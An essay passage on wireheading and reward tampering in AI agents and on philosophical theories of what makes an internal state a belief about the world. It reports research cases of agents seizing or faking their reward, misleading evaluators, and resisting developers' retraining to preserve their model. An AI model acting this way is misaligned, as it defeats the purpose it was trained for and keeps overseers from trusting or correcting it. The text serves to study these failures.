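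A person can even want something without knowing it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and said both buttons were worthless. They kept pressing the cocaine button more, though they often insisted that they were trying both equally. Neither pleasure nor a belief about which button was better explains their choices.

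### From the rat to the program

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI agent receives a number called a reward as it acts, and a learning or planning procedure looks for behaviour that brings more of it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, matches the rat's pushing of the bar to the agent's action, and the current to the reward. An agent that finds a way to raise its reward directly is therefore in much the same position as the rat. The match is less exact for agents with no reward signal. Hibbard suggests using the delusion box for those agents, a formal device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

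Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built a demonstration of the reward-seizing kind of wireheading. Its agent is a scaled-down version of AIXI, a theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent that assigns probabilities to many possible environments and plans for the most expected reward. The agent moves around a grid maze, looking for a hidden tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify itself. The agent searches normally until this second tile is within six steps, which is as far ahead as it plans, and then heads straight for it. Once it gets there, everything it perceives carries the maximum reward, so no action can earn more than any other, and the agent stops doing anything useful.

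Some made-up numbers show why it turns aside. Suppose that the maximum reward is 100 per step and the self-modification tile is two steps away. Going there leaves four steps at 100 each, for a total of 400. Suppose also that there is one chance in five that the dispenser is two steps away in the other direction, and that a dispenser pays 100 on three steps out of four. Looking for it is then worth

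$$0.2 \times 4 \times 75 = 60.$$

An agent that scores only reward should choose the tile. It predicts that the tile will bring maximum reward, and it is right.

### What each of them gets around

Normally, an animal acts on the world, its senses register the result, it forms beliefs about what happened, and part of its brain evaluates the outcome. The electrode, the tile and the tank intervene at different points in this process.

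| | Rat at the lever | Agent on the grid | Customer in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the subject gets | Electric current | Maximum reward | Convincing experiences |
| What the intervention bypasses | Food, the senses and normal evaluation | The dispenser and the normal way of setting rewards | The outside world and real action in it |
| Is the subject deceived? | Apparently not | No | Yes |
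| Does it keep accurate beliefs about its situation? | It learns where the stimulation is | It can | No |
| Is anything felt? | Perhaps pleasure, perhaps only an urge | Nothing in the set-up requires it | Yes, by design |

The tank is the only one of the three that depends on a false belief. It supplies false evidence to a mind that otherwise works normally, so the customer concludes that they are writing a novel. The agent on the grid may not know where the dispenser is, but it doesn't wrongly think that it has found the dispenser. Ordinary addicts are often in a similar position, since they can know exactly what a drug is doing to their lives and still want it.

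An agent that fakes its own sensory input isn't always fooled by it. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera pointed at the floor. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, it bypasses its senses, much as the tank bypasses its customers' senses. But if the robot remembers the tape, it can still believe that the floor is filthy. In Nozick's 1989 version, the tank's customers forget that they chose to enter. If they remembered, they would know that their experiences weren't real, as people watching a film do.

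These differences make the experience machine a better model than wireheading for a belief-goal. We can see this by changing only what the subject believes. Suppose a programmer edits the grid agent's memory so that it believes its reward is zero, while the actual signal stays at the maximum. If the agent's utility function scores the signal, its goal is still fully met. Now suppose a customer in the tank stops believing that they have written a novel. If their goal was to believe it, the goal has failed, however well the tank is working.

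A reward-seizer's goal concerns a signal, which may be stored in a computer's memory or arrive from outside, so it isn't a belief-goal. The designer of a cleaning robot may take a high reward to mean that the floor is clean, but an agent that seeks the reward itself doesn't need it to mean anything.

The tank is also an imperfect model of a belief-goal, because it provides pleasure as well as beliefs, and some customers might care only about the pleasure. Tomasik (2014) adapts it into a closer model, a machine that makes you believe that you, your family and the whole world are perfectly happy when they aren't. He observes that people rarely do this to themselves, because the brain has no direct connection that would let them rewrite a belief at will. Someone running from a predator can't decide to believe that they are relaxing on a beach. People can only do things that they expect to change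 their minds, such as joining a cult. A program with access to its own memory might be able to rewrite its beliefs directly.

If designers score a system on low uncertainty, it could therefore cheat in two ways. It could write "0 bits of uncertainty" into the file that holds its score while remaining as unsure as before, which would be like stepping on the tile. Or it could make itself certain without good evidence, which would be more like entering the tank. Locking the score file prevents only the first. For example, when developers reward a language model for being confident, it may become overconfident even though it can't change the score directly.

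### Does a trained system want its reward?

The grid agent pursues reward because its planner adds up expected reward and picks the action with the highest total. In many other AI systems, a training algorithm instead uses reward to adjust a neural network so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high reward. The finished network may never calculate anything about reward.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, bases an objection on this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that the trained system need not end up wanting reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might come to want rubbish in bins, or just to approach rubbish whenever it sees some. If it wants rubbish in bins, it has a reason to avoid a button that delivers reward directly, because pressing the button would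 train it to press buttons instead.

Tomasik had already described how an agent like this would reason about rewriting its code to report maximum reward. The rewrite looks excellent if the agent judges the result by what the new code would report, but terrible if it judges by what it currently cares about, because it would stop working on those things. Hibbard similarly explains that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. Tomasik thinks capable AI systems would mostly avoid wireheading for this reason, though he calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of real systems that did wirehead.

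Olds's rats are a partial counterexample. They had no interest in the current before they felt it, but a rat with an electrode in the best spots began searching eagerly after the first shock. When the researchers turned off the current, the first rat to use the lever pressed it about seven times and went to sleep, so it wasn't simply attached to the lever. A reward can therefore become something that an animal pursues, at least when the animal gets it directly and often. Experience with a reward doesn't always have this effect, though. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

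A capable system might also work out that it can seize its reward before it has ever done so. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue for this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. During training, the number on the box always matches the number the camera sees, so the agent can't tell which one its reward depends on. But it can find out by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the lens. If its reward goes up, the agent has learned that its reward depends on what the camera sees, and its best plan is then to control that.

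This argument assumes that the agent is trying to find out what produces its reward so that it can get more, and Turner denies that training has to create such an agent. Training could still favour one, because human evaluators make mistakes, and a system that predicts what they will reward can score higher than one that just does the job well. A weak system may be unable to predict those mistakes, so developers can learn little from its honest work about what goals the same training would give a stronger system.

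## Does acting on a model of the world mean wanting only what is in the model?

The grid agent in the AIXI demonstration headed for the self-modification tile because its planner predicted the most reward there. An agent with a different goal would have to plan in much the same way. It can't try every option in reality, so it uses a *world model* to predict what each action would lead to, then takes the action with the best predicted outcome.

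This suggests an argument that nobody has world-goals. Every planner ranks its options by what happens in its model, and the model is inside the planner. So a planner can care only about something inside itself. For example, parents who buy life insurance want only a certain outcome in their model of the future.

### The argument from planning

The forum essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* describes a powerful AI that searches its world model for good plans. If the model were perfect, a plan that worked in it would work equally well in reality, but with an imperfect model, a deep search may find a plan that works only in the model. The essay compares this to games between strong chess engines, where both engines sometimes calculate that they are slightly ahead. Each engine steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game drifts into positions where their ratings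 differ most.

An agent can guard against this by relying on the most robust parts of its model, and the essay describes much of science as a way of finding such parts. But the essay claims that an agent might know how its model differs from reality, "not care", and keep using the model to choose plans. In its example, an AI's model contains a false belief that planning against humans leads straight to a disastrous ending, and the training process deliberately leaves this belief uncorrected. The AI can tell from its training history that this ending never happened. But when it considers repairing its model, it has to evaluate the repair with the unrepaired model, which predicts that a repaired AI would plan against humans and meet the disastrous ending. The AI therefore leaves the false belief alone.

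The example shows that a false belief can prevent its own correction, but not that the AI's goal is about the belief. Someone who is sure that doctors kill their patients won't see a doctor about this belief, but still wants to stay alive. The AI also seems to have two conflicting beliefs about the ending, and its planner uses only one of them. That is a fault in how this AI uses its knowledge, and other planners needn't have it.

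A simpler problem with the argument is that a planner that wanted only a good outcome in its model would have one as soon as it finished its search, and would then have no reason to act. One reader of the essay suggests that a very advanced AI might end up like this, arranging an imaginary world much as people arrange buildings in the game SimCity. The essay's author sees no contradiction in the idea. But such an AI would differ from one that uses its model to decide what to do in the real world, and the argument from planning was supposed to apply to both.

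### Two formulas

The mistake is easier to find if we write out what a planner calculates. Let $B(s \mid a)$ be the agent's present probability that action $a$ will lead to the world state $s$, and let $u(s)$ be how good that state is. An agent with a world-goal picks the action with the highest

$$V_{\text{world}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s).$$

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to define what they call a utility agent. Now let $b$ be a state of belief that the agent might end up in, and let $g(b)$ be how good it is to have those beliefs. An agent with a belief-goal picks the action with the highest

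$$V_{\text{belief}}(a) = \sum_{b} B(b \mid a)\,g(b).$$

Both agents calculate with their present beliefs, $B$, so both calculations happen inside the head. The world-goal agent uses $B$ to estimate how good the world will be, while the belief-goal agent uses $B$ to estimate how good its own future beliefs will be.

Suppose a cook in bed is 70% confident that the oven is off. The world formula gives 1 if the oven ends up off and 0 if it ends up on. The belief formula gives the cook's final credence that the oven is off. The cook could go to the kitchen and turn the dial, which works 98% of the time, or take a pill that makes people certain their oven is off.

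| Action | Value by the world formula | Value by the belief formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in bed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Look at the oven without touching it | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Turn the dial to "off" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Take the pill | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The formulas agree about everything except the pill. If the cook only looks, there is a 70% chance of becoming certain that the oven is off and a 30% chance of becoming certain that it is on, so the cook's average future credence in "off" is still 0.7. In general, an agent that updates its beliefs by conditionalization expects its future credence in a claim to equal its present one, on average. The pill breaks this rule because it changes the belief without supplying any evidence. Only the belief-goal agent gains by being fooled. (The first three rows match because the cook scores confidence in "off". A cook who scored certainty of any kind would get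 full marks just for looking.)

Someone who accepts the argument from planning could reply that no computer can feed an actual oven into a formula. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent evaluates its utility function itself, and so has to use its own internal representation of the state. But the world-goal agent still scores that representation by what it represents, which is the oven. The reply would succeed only if nothing in the model stood for anything outside it, and whether that is so depends on how internal states get their content.

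### An agent that could fool itself but doesn't

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a way to build agents using the world formula. The agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the modelled state of the environment rather than directly from those observations. Hibbard supports the proposal with examples of agents that could use a delusion box but choose not to.

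In an invented example, a robot has to keep a lamp lit but can see the lamp only through a sensor. It can also switch on a delusion box that makes the sensor read "lit" whether or not the lamp is lit. After some experimenting, the robot finds that readings taken with the box on don't help it predict readings taken once the box is off again. The model that best predicts its readings therefore has separate variables for the lamp and the box.

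Suppose that repairing the lamp works nine times in ten, and that an unrepaired lamp is lit two times in ten. If the robot's utility depends on the sensor reading, repairing the lamp is worth 0.9 and using the box is worth 1. If its utility depends on the lamp variable, repairing is still worth 0.9 but using the box is worth only 0.2. The robot knows what the box does, so a false reading wouldn't make it any more confident that the lamp is lit.

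Everitt and Hutter prove a more general result. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a more intelligent one will realise that it can make its sensors always report the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this option to plugging into Nozick's experience machine, and conclude that an agent that maximises reward would plug in and a utility agent would not.

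Their proof divides each world state into two parts. The delusion, $d$, is whatever is distorting the agent's reward signal. Everything else, including the chessboard, is called the inner state, $x$, although most of it lies outside the agent. If utility depends only on the inner state, then

$$V_{\text{world}}(a) = \sum_{x} u(x) \sum_{d} B(x, d \mid a) = \sum_{x} u(x)\,B(x \mid a).$$

Since $u$ does not depend on $d$, summing the probabilities of the different delusions removes $d$ from the calculation. An action that changes only the reward signal therefore does not change the total, so the agent has no incentive to take it.

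The proof is short because it assumes most of what it concludes. Sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over world states can still depend on them. Everitt and Hutter construct such a function, which scores the reward after the delusion has distorted it. An agent with this function would hold its reward at the maximum. They also point out that an agent with no incentive to delude itself could still do so by accident, and that someone else could tamper with its sensors.

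A different problem arises when an agent has to learn its goal from its rewards. Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a loss is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. A loss then has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But the agent could lose on purpose and rig its reward to read 1. It would then conclude from the reward that losses are good, so it calculates that the plan is worth 1. The agent uses the reward only as evidence about its goal, but by rigging the reward it can mislead itself about that goal.

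Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. They propose allowing an action only if the rewards the agent expects to see afterwards match those predicted by its current beliefs about the goal. Rigging the reward fails this test, because the agent is certain it will see a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a one-third chance that a loss deserves it. In a toy experiment with 20 possible states, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state with a rigged reward, while the restricted agent could usually choose only states with unrigged rewards. The theory covers only agents that act once, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences of actions for later work.

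### Finding the lamp and keeping the goal

For Hibbard's proposal to work, the utility function has to pick out the right thing in a model that the agent has learned. This is easy if the model has one variable for a lamp and one for a box. It may be very hard in a neural network, whose internal representations are often opaque to its designers. *The Pointers Problem* treats human values as a function of *latent variables*, which are things in a person's model that the person doesn't observe directly. It places the conceptual difficulty in the "pointers" to these variables, not in the values. If the lamp robot's designers mistakenly attached its utility to the sensor reading, the robot would use the delusion box.

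The agent also has to judge possible changes to its goal by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess agent that submits its moves through a text interface and finds a bug in it. By typing a command instead of a move, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three agents that might face this choice:

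- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it types the command.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that a new one would change how it plays. It sees no harm in the command and may type it.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and foresees that it would stop trying to win, so it carries on playing chess.

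Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent is realistic in this sense. Tomasik's informal argument that capable AI systems would mostly avoid wireheading depends on the same condition. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* gives an earlier proof for agents that modify themselves only when this strictly increases their expected utility. Because these agents measure the increase with their present utility function, they never count replacing it as an improvement. Hibbard showed only that at least one of the best plans leaves the utility function unchanged, whereas Everitt and colleagues showed that essentially all of them do.

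### Rewarding histories and beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for reward functions that an agent has no reason to fool. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid, pushing diamonds and rocks. It sees only four tiles at a time and earns reward for each diamond it appears to see in a goal area. It can visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns most by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

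A *history-based* reward depends on everything the agent has done and observed, not just on its latest observation. The reward function can therefore withhold reward if the agent has visited the tile with the fakes. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward can always prevent this kind of cheating if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the reward function can reward the agent only for as long as it follows that policy. On the grid, the policy is to take one step up, move to the right and then stop. They acknowledge that this method isn't very practical, because designers who already knew the right policy could usually program it directly.

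A *belief-based* reward, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Hibbard, depends on the agent's current beliefs about the world. Like the belief formula, it makes the goal a function of the agent's own beliefs. But the agent judges its future beliefs by what its present predictive model implies given its whole history, including the fact that it added the fakes. The same rule would remove the cook's reason to take the pill. Under the cook's present model, the chance that the oven is off is still 0.7, even if the cook takes the pill and feels certain. So a designer can define a goal over beliefs without giving the agent a reason to deceive itself, as long as the agent judges its future beliefs in this way.

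Some unwanted incentives remain. For example, an agent may try to preserve its present model, even when its developers want to train it further, if it foresees that a new model might store the same beliefs differently. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the second replaced the first, a reward function that reads these numbers could start rewarding the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its model will never change, provided that the model affects the outside world only through the agent's actions.

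Even then, the reward function must be based on a correct interpretation of the agent's beliefs. If some beliefs are misinterpreted, the agent can earn reward by getting into a belief state that the function wrongly counts as success. The agent's history must also contain enough information to show whether the agent has done the task. Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams and leave tests on trained agents for later work, so it is unclear how well belief-based rewards would work in a large neural network.

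### Goals as models

All of these proposals describe a goal as a function that assigns numbers to outcomes. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) suggests that a goal is a model, much like a world model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea comes from predictive processing, which treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. This lets us talk about how far an agent's beliefs are from its goal, and about the agent moving towards that goal.

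Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they can score almost any possible world, but usually by simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. Goal-models are "local but deep". An architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a great cathedral should fit together, but be unable to say how far some other cathedral falls short of it. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

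Even if goals are models, an agent can want something outside the model. An architect who already has a complete idea of a cathedral still wants the building. A more worrying possibility is that an agent might try to reduce the distance between its goal-model and its world model, which it could do by changing the world and observing the result, but also by changing its beliefs about the world. Ngo thinks people sometimes do something similar with their identities. Someone who thinks "I'm a good person" may choose plans that fit this description, but may also avoid evidence against it. An agent whose goal is to make the *world* match its goal-model has no reason to avoid evidence that the two don't match.

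Ngo describes the idea as still inchoate, but one reader of the essay points to a simple working example, the decision transformer, a network trained to predict recorded behaviour such as Atari games. To use it as an agent, people specify that the player will eventually win and have the network predict the player's next action. It has no utility function or reward function, and its beliefs stay fixed while it plays. It works fairly well, although it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win. The network uses a predictive model at every step, but nothing in it scores some beliefs higher than others.

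### When the model is wrong

Agents can pursue their goals only through their models, as the argument from planning rightly holds, so a mistake in the model can be disastrous. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and gets shot while trying to dry their hair. They wanted dry hair, and the false belief led them to a terrible way of getting it.

AI researchers call a related problem *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) explains that an agent planning in an imperfect model can discover events whose likelihood the model misestimates, then choose plans whose very high predicted returns don't carry over to the real environment. This is worse than bad luck because searching for the best-looking plan tends to select the errors that make plans look good.

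*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in reality. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large enough range of policies. Exploitation can still occur when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies. But the paper also derives a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan and still avoid exploitation, under a relaxed definition that tolerates small errors.

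In practice, a model's errors can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent that plans in a learned model on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated control task. Over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, the agent's predicted returns were close to its actual ones. The paper suggests this is probably because the agent plans only a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. A reader of the forum essay similarly says that companies get better at reducing their taxes by trying things and learning from the results, without a perfect model of tax law.

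*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a faulty model reverses the ranking of two policies, some other reward function would reverse it too, even for an agent with a perfect model. So if an agent chooses the worse policy, we can't tell from that choice alone whether it misunderstands the world or wants something different from what we thought.

We can tell these cases apart by correcting the agent's beliefs. If we tell Hibbard's unlucky person that the hair dryer is a pistol, they will put it down. The cook with the belief-goal already knows that the pill does nothing to the oven, so telling them this won't stop them from taking it.

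## What makes an internal state a belief about the world?

A pill can make the cook wrong about the oven only if the cook has beliefs about the oven, which requires something in the cook's head to stand for the oven. Many philosophers think an internal state stands for a thing because of some link between them. On this view, a state might count as a belief about diamonds because diamonds have caused states like it, or because such states have helped an animal or a machine deal with diamonds.

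If so, belief-goals may involve the outside world more than they seem to. Suppose a machine's only goal is to believe that there is a diamond in its tray. No state of the machine counts as that belief without the right link to diamonds, so the machine can't achieve its goal without one. The content of the goal therefore seems to involve diamonds. This conclusion runs opposite to that of the argument from planning, which was meant to show that every goal is about internal states.

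### A detector that also fires for glass

Imagine the machine sorts stones. When a diamond lands in the tray, a group of memory cells switches on and an arm moves the stone to the diamond bin. Well-cut glass sometimes switches on the same cells. Most of us would say that the active cells (state D) mean "diamond" and that the machine is mistaken about the glass.

It is hard to say why. The simplest theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, implies that a state can never be wrong. Diamonds and glass both cause D, so D would mean "diamond or glass" and the machine would be right both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this the *disjunction problem*, a name that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

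Tampering means deliberately causing one's own error, so a theory of belief that doesn't allow for error can't allow for tampering. A machine that wanted to believe it had a diamond could trigger its internal state D by dropping a piece of glass into its own tray. If D meant "diamond or glass", the resulting belief would be true, and the trick would not count as self-deception.

### Three accounts of the same mistake

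Fred Dretske's account starts from information. In his sense, D *indicates* a diamond only if there is one and, given D and suitable background conditions, the probability of a diamond is one. If the tray holds only glass, D doesn't indicate a diamond, so indication can't be false. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, as a heart does when it stops pumping, so D can represent a diamond when there isn't one.

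In one version of the theory, D acquires its function during training. A teacher makes sure that D responds to diamonds and not to glass, and any response to glass after training is a mistake. Fodor objected that a convincing piece of glass on the last day of training would have triggered D too, so we could just as well say that the machine learned to detect diamonds or glass. Engineers might reply that they meant it to detect diamonds, but then D gets its meaning from them, as a stop sign gets its meaning from the people who use it, and we still need to explain what gives the engineers' own thoughts their content.

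Dretske also discussed a natural case that looks like tampering. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north and so down into the low-oxygen mud they need. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's own magnets then seem to misrepresent where that mud is. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Dretske saw that we could also describe their function as indicating the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

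The sorting machine raises the same difficulty. If D has the function of indicating a certain glint at the camera, then glass with that glint makes D true. Dretske answered that a state can represent a distant thing if the system can keep learning new ways to detect it. A machine that can learn to weigh, scratch and X-ray stones has no fixed list of nearby signals for D to stand for, so D more plausibly stands for the diamond. Philosophers still dispute whether this solves the problem.

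Ruth Millikan pays more attention to how the rest of the system uses the state. In her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog's tongue shoots out. This behaviour helped the frog's ancestors survive because it often caught food, so Millikan takes the signal to mean that there is food, even though the frog can't see whether something is nutritious.

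Suppose the stones in the diamond bin become drill tips, and training kept the machine's present settings because those drills cut rock, which glass tips wouldn't have done. On Millikan's account, D means "diamond", so D is false when glass in the tray switches it on, even if the glass glints. Karen Neander would probably disagree. She holds that a sensory state represents what the system has the function of responding to, and a frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things, not to nutritional value. By the same reasoning, D would mean something like "clear, bright stone". Glass would then not make D false, but switching D on with a wire while the tray was empty would.

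Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, doesn't use functions. Glass triggers D only because diamonds do and the machine confuses the two. If diamonds stopped triggering D, glass would stop as well, but if the machine learned to recognise glass, diamonds would still trigger D. The theory has three conditions for D to mean "diamond":

- It is a law that diamonds cause D.
- Anything else that causes D does so only because diamonds do, and the reverse is not true.
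- This dependence holds at the present moment and is not just a fact about how D developed.

The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food made them salivate earlier, but their salivation is not a thought about food.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised two objections. First, if the machine can't tell diamonds from glass, breaking either connection also breaks the other, so the dependence is symmetrical and D means neither. Second, an electrode could trigger D whether or not diamonds do, which violates the second condition. Since an electrode can probably trigger almost any brain state, hardly any brain states would have content. A theory should handle this case correctly, because switching a state on directly is the plainest kind of tampering.

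None of these accounts has general support. They all try to explain how a state can be about diamonds when no diamond is present. If a theory of either kind succeeded, an agent could still deceive itself by producing such a state without any diamonds.

The choice of theory also affects whether we should count a language model's internal states as being about the world. A model trained only on text has never received camera images of a diamond, but people who had handled diamonds wrote some of the text. If an indirect causal chain is enough, some of the model's internal states could be about diamonds. If content depends on what training selected a state for, the answer is less clear, because the state may have survived only because it helped to predict words. Even if a state is about diamonds, it could be active when what it represents is false.

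Theories of content apply to goals as well as beliefs. David Papineau holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect for which natural selection or learning favoured it. Critics reply that there are usually several such effects. A desire for food leads to eating, then to the absorption of nutrients and eventually to greater fitness, and all of these effects helped the desire to be selected. Papineau responds by picking out the most immediate effect that is specific to the desire. A trained machine could be just as hard to interpret, since the same internal state might have led to diamonds in the bin, a camera image of diamonds in the bin and a high reward.

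### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's best-known thought experiment supports the idea that content depends on things outside the head. Putnam (1973) imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures and pressures, fills the lakes and falls as rain. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same thing there, but would change their minds when they learned that the liquid was XYZ.

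Suppose that someone on Earth has an exact counterpart on Twin Earth. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the two as being in the same *narrow* psychological state, which is their state considered apart from their surroundings. But the word "water" applies to H₂O when the person on Earth uses it and to XYZ when the counterpart does. In *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), Putnam used the case to argue that meanings "ain't in the head". He originally applied the argument only to meanings but, according to the New Statesman (2025), later decided that it must apply to thoughts too, so that people on Twin Earth don't have thoughts about water.

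Consider two sorting machines with identical memory cells and wiring. One learned to sort diamonds on Earth, and the other learned on a planet whose glittering stones are a different mineral. State D, a pattern of active cells, means "diamond" only in the Earth machine. So a goal of having those cells active is different from a goal of believing that there is a diamond in the tray. The machine from the other planet can activate the cells, but none of its states is a belief about diamonds.

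### In the vat since birth, or since yesterday

Putnam also applied this idea to the brain in a vat, a brain that has always received its experiences from a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains that, for Putnam, the word "tree" refers to trees only if there is some causal connection between uses of the word and real trees. The brain in a vat has no such connection, so it can't have thoughts about trees. For the same reason, it can't have thoughts about brains or vats. Putnam concluded that we can know we are not brains in vats, because a brain in a vat could not think that it was one.

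Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, also argues that a lifelong vat-dweller could have mostly true beliefs, but for different reasons. Suppose physicists discovered that quarks and electrons consist of something more basic, a level of bits that a computation controls. We would conclude that tables are ultimately made of bits, not that there are no tables. Tables would also still exist if we learned that beings outside space and time had created the universe, or that our minds were outside physical space and interacted with it from there.

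Chalmers argues that being in a lifelong, fully detailed simulation amounts to all three of these discoveries, plus the discovery that the creators designed the computation as a simulation. Someone in such a simulation should therefore believe that tables exist and consist of bits. When this person thinks "I am in Tucson", the thought is about a virtual Tucson, and the person may well be there. Chalmers doesn't rely on Putnam's causal theory, because a causal connection isn't always enough for a word to refer to something. For example, early chemists' use of "phlogiston" had causes in the world, even though phlogiston didn't exist.

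Several philosophers reject this conclusion. Hanley (2016) argues that Chalmers's view doesn't defeat scepticism, basing the argument on the meaning of words for kinds of things. Terence Horgan objects that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, which a brain in a vat wrongly attributes to its surroundings. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers concedes that experience may present us with an absolute space that doesn't exist in a simulation. But he replies that relativity suggests it doesn't exist in our universe either, and that ordinary claims about size, such as that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, are still true.

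A person who entered the simulation recently, however, would have false beliefs about his current surroundings. Chalmers imagines that someone plugged him in yesterday without his noticing, and that he now seems to be gambling in Las Vegas. His idea of Las Vegas comes from the ordinary world where he has spent most of his life, so he believes he is in the real city. That belief is false, because he is in a laboratory in Tucson. His older beliefs, such as that he was born in Sydney, are still true.

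Nozick's customers are in this second position. They learned what novels and friends are before they entered the tank, so a customer who believes "I have written a novel" is wrong. The people in De Brigard's reversed story, who learn that they have been in a machine all their lives, may have been wrong about much less. But they could still be wrong about the people they love. Chalmers thinks words like "friend" don't shift meaning as easily as "Tucson" or "hair" do, so a lifelong resident has real friends only if there are other minds in the simulation.

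A system that plans to deceive itself is also like the new arrival, since it already has the concepts it will misapply. If it stayed in a simulation long enough, its states might gradually come to represent virtual diamonds. Its beliefs would become true again, but they would no longer be about diamonds, so they wouldn't fulfil its original goal.

### Having the state, having the belief and knowing

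We now have three goals that might sound alike: having certain cells active, believing that there is a diamond in the tray, and knowing that there is. All three differ from the world-goal of having a diamond in the tray. The table shows which goals each situation would fulfil, assuming that a state keeps its content when a wire triggers it.

| Situation | D is active | Machine believes there is a diamond | Machine knows there is a diamond | There is a diamond |
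|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twin machine sorts one of its own planet's stones | Yes | No | No | No |
| A wire switches on D while the tray is empty | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A wire switches on D, and there happens to be a diamond in the tray | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The machine examines a diamond carefully and recognises it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A diamond arrives while the camera is off | No | No | No | Yes |

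The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that knowing is a mental state in its own right, and that it is *factive*, meaning that one can know something only if it is true. If he is right, a goal can be entirely about one's own mind and still depend on the outside world. Suppose that a thief replaces the diamond with glass overnight and the machine notices nothing. Its belief stays the same but is now false, as when the housemate turned on the oven. The machine no longer knows that there is a diamond, so if knowing this was its goal, the goal has failed, and it would have had a reason to lock the door.

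Philosophers who reject Williamson's view can accept nearly all of this. Many would analyse knowledge as a belief that meets further conditions, including truth. They agree that knowledge depends on what the world is like, but would say that a goal of knowing is only partly about one's own mind. The disagreement affects how we classify the goal more than what would fulfil it.

Knowing *whether* there is a diamond is a less demanding goal. Like the cook's goal of being right about the oven, it can be met whatever the facts are, so a machine with this goal wouldn't lock the door to keep the diamond in.

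Knowledge also requires more than a true belief. In the third row of the table, the machine's belief is true only by luck, because the wire would have produced the same belief if the tray had been empty. A system whose goal is knowledge therefore has no reason to use the wire, even when the belief it produces happens to be true.

In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) argues that people and many other animals want knowledge for its own sake. Rhesus monkeys will give up some juice to learn the result of a gamble even when they can't use the information, and they give up most when the odds are close to even. In another experiment, people waiting in a room could pass the time by clicking pens. On average they clicked 4.2 pens that might give them an electric shock, 1.7 that certainly wouldn't and 1.0 that certainly would.

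These experiments show a desire to settle questions, but even a false answer can settle a question. Peter Carruthers, who agrees that many animals are curious, writes at one point that curiosity's reward is acquiring a belief that answers the question. Nagel objects that false answers and lucky guesses would then be rewarding too. An animal that merely stopped hesitating would become bolder but no better informed, and it is hard to see why evolution would favour that.

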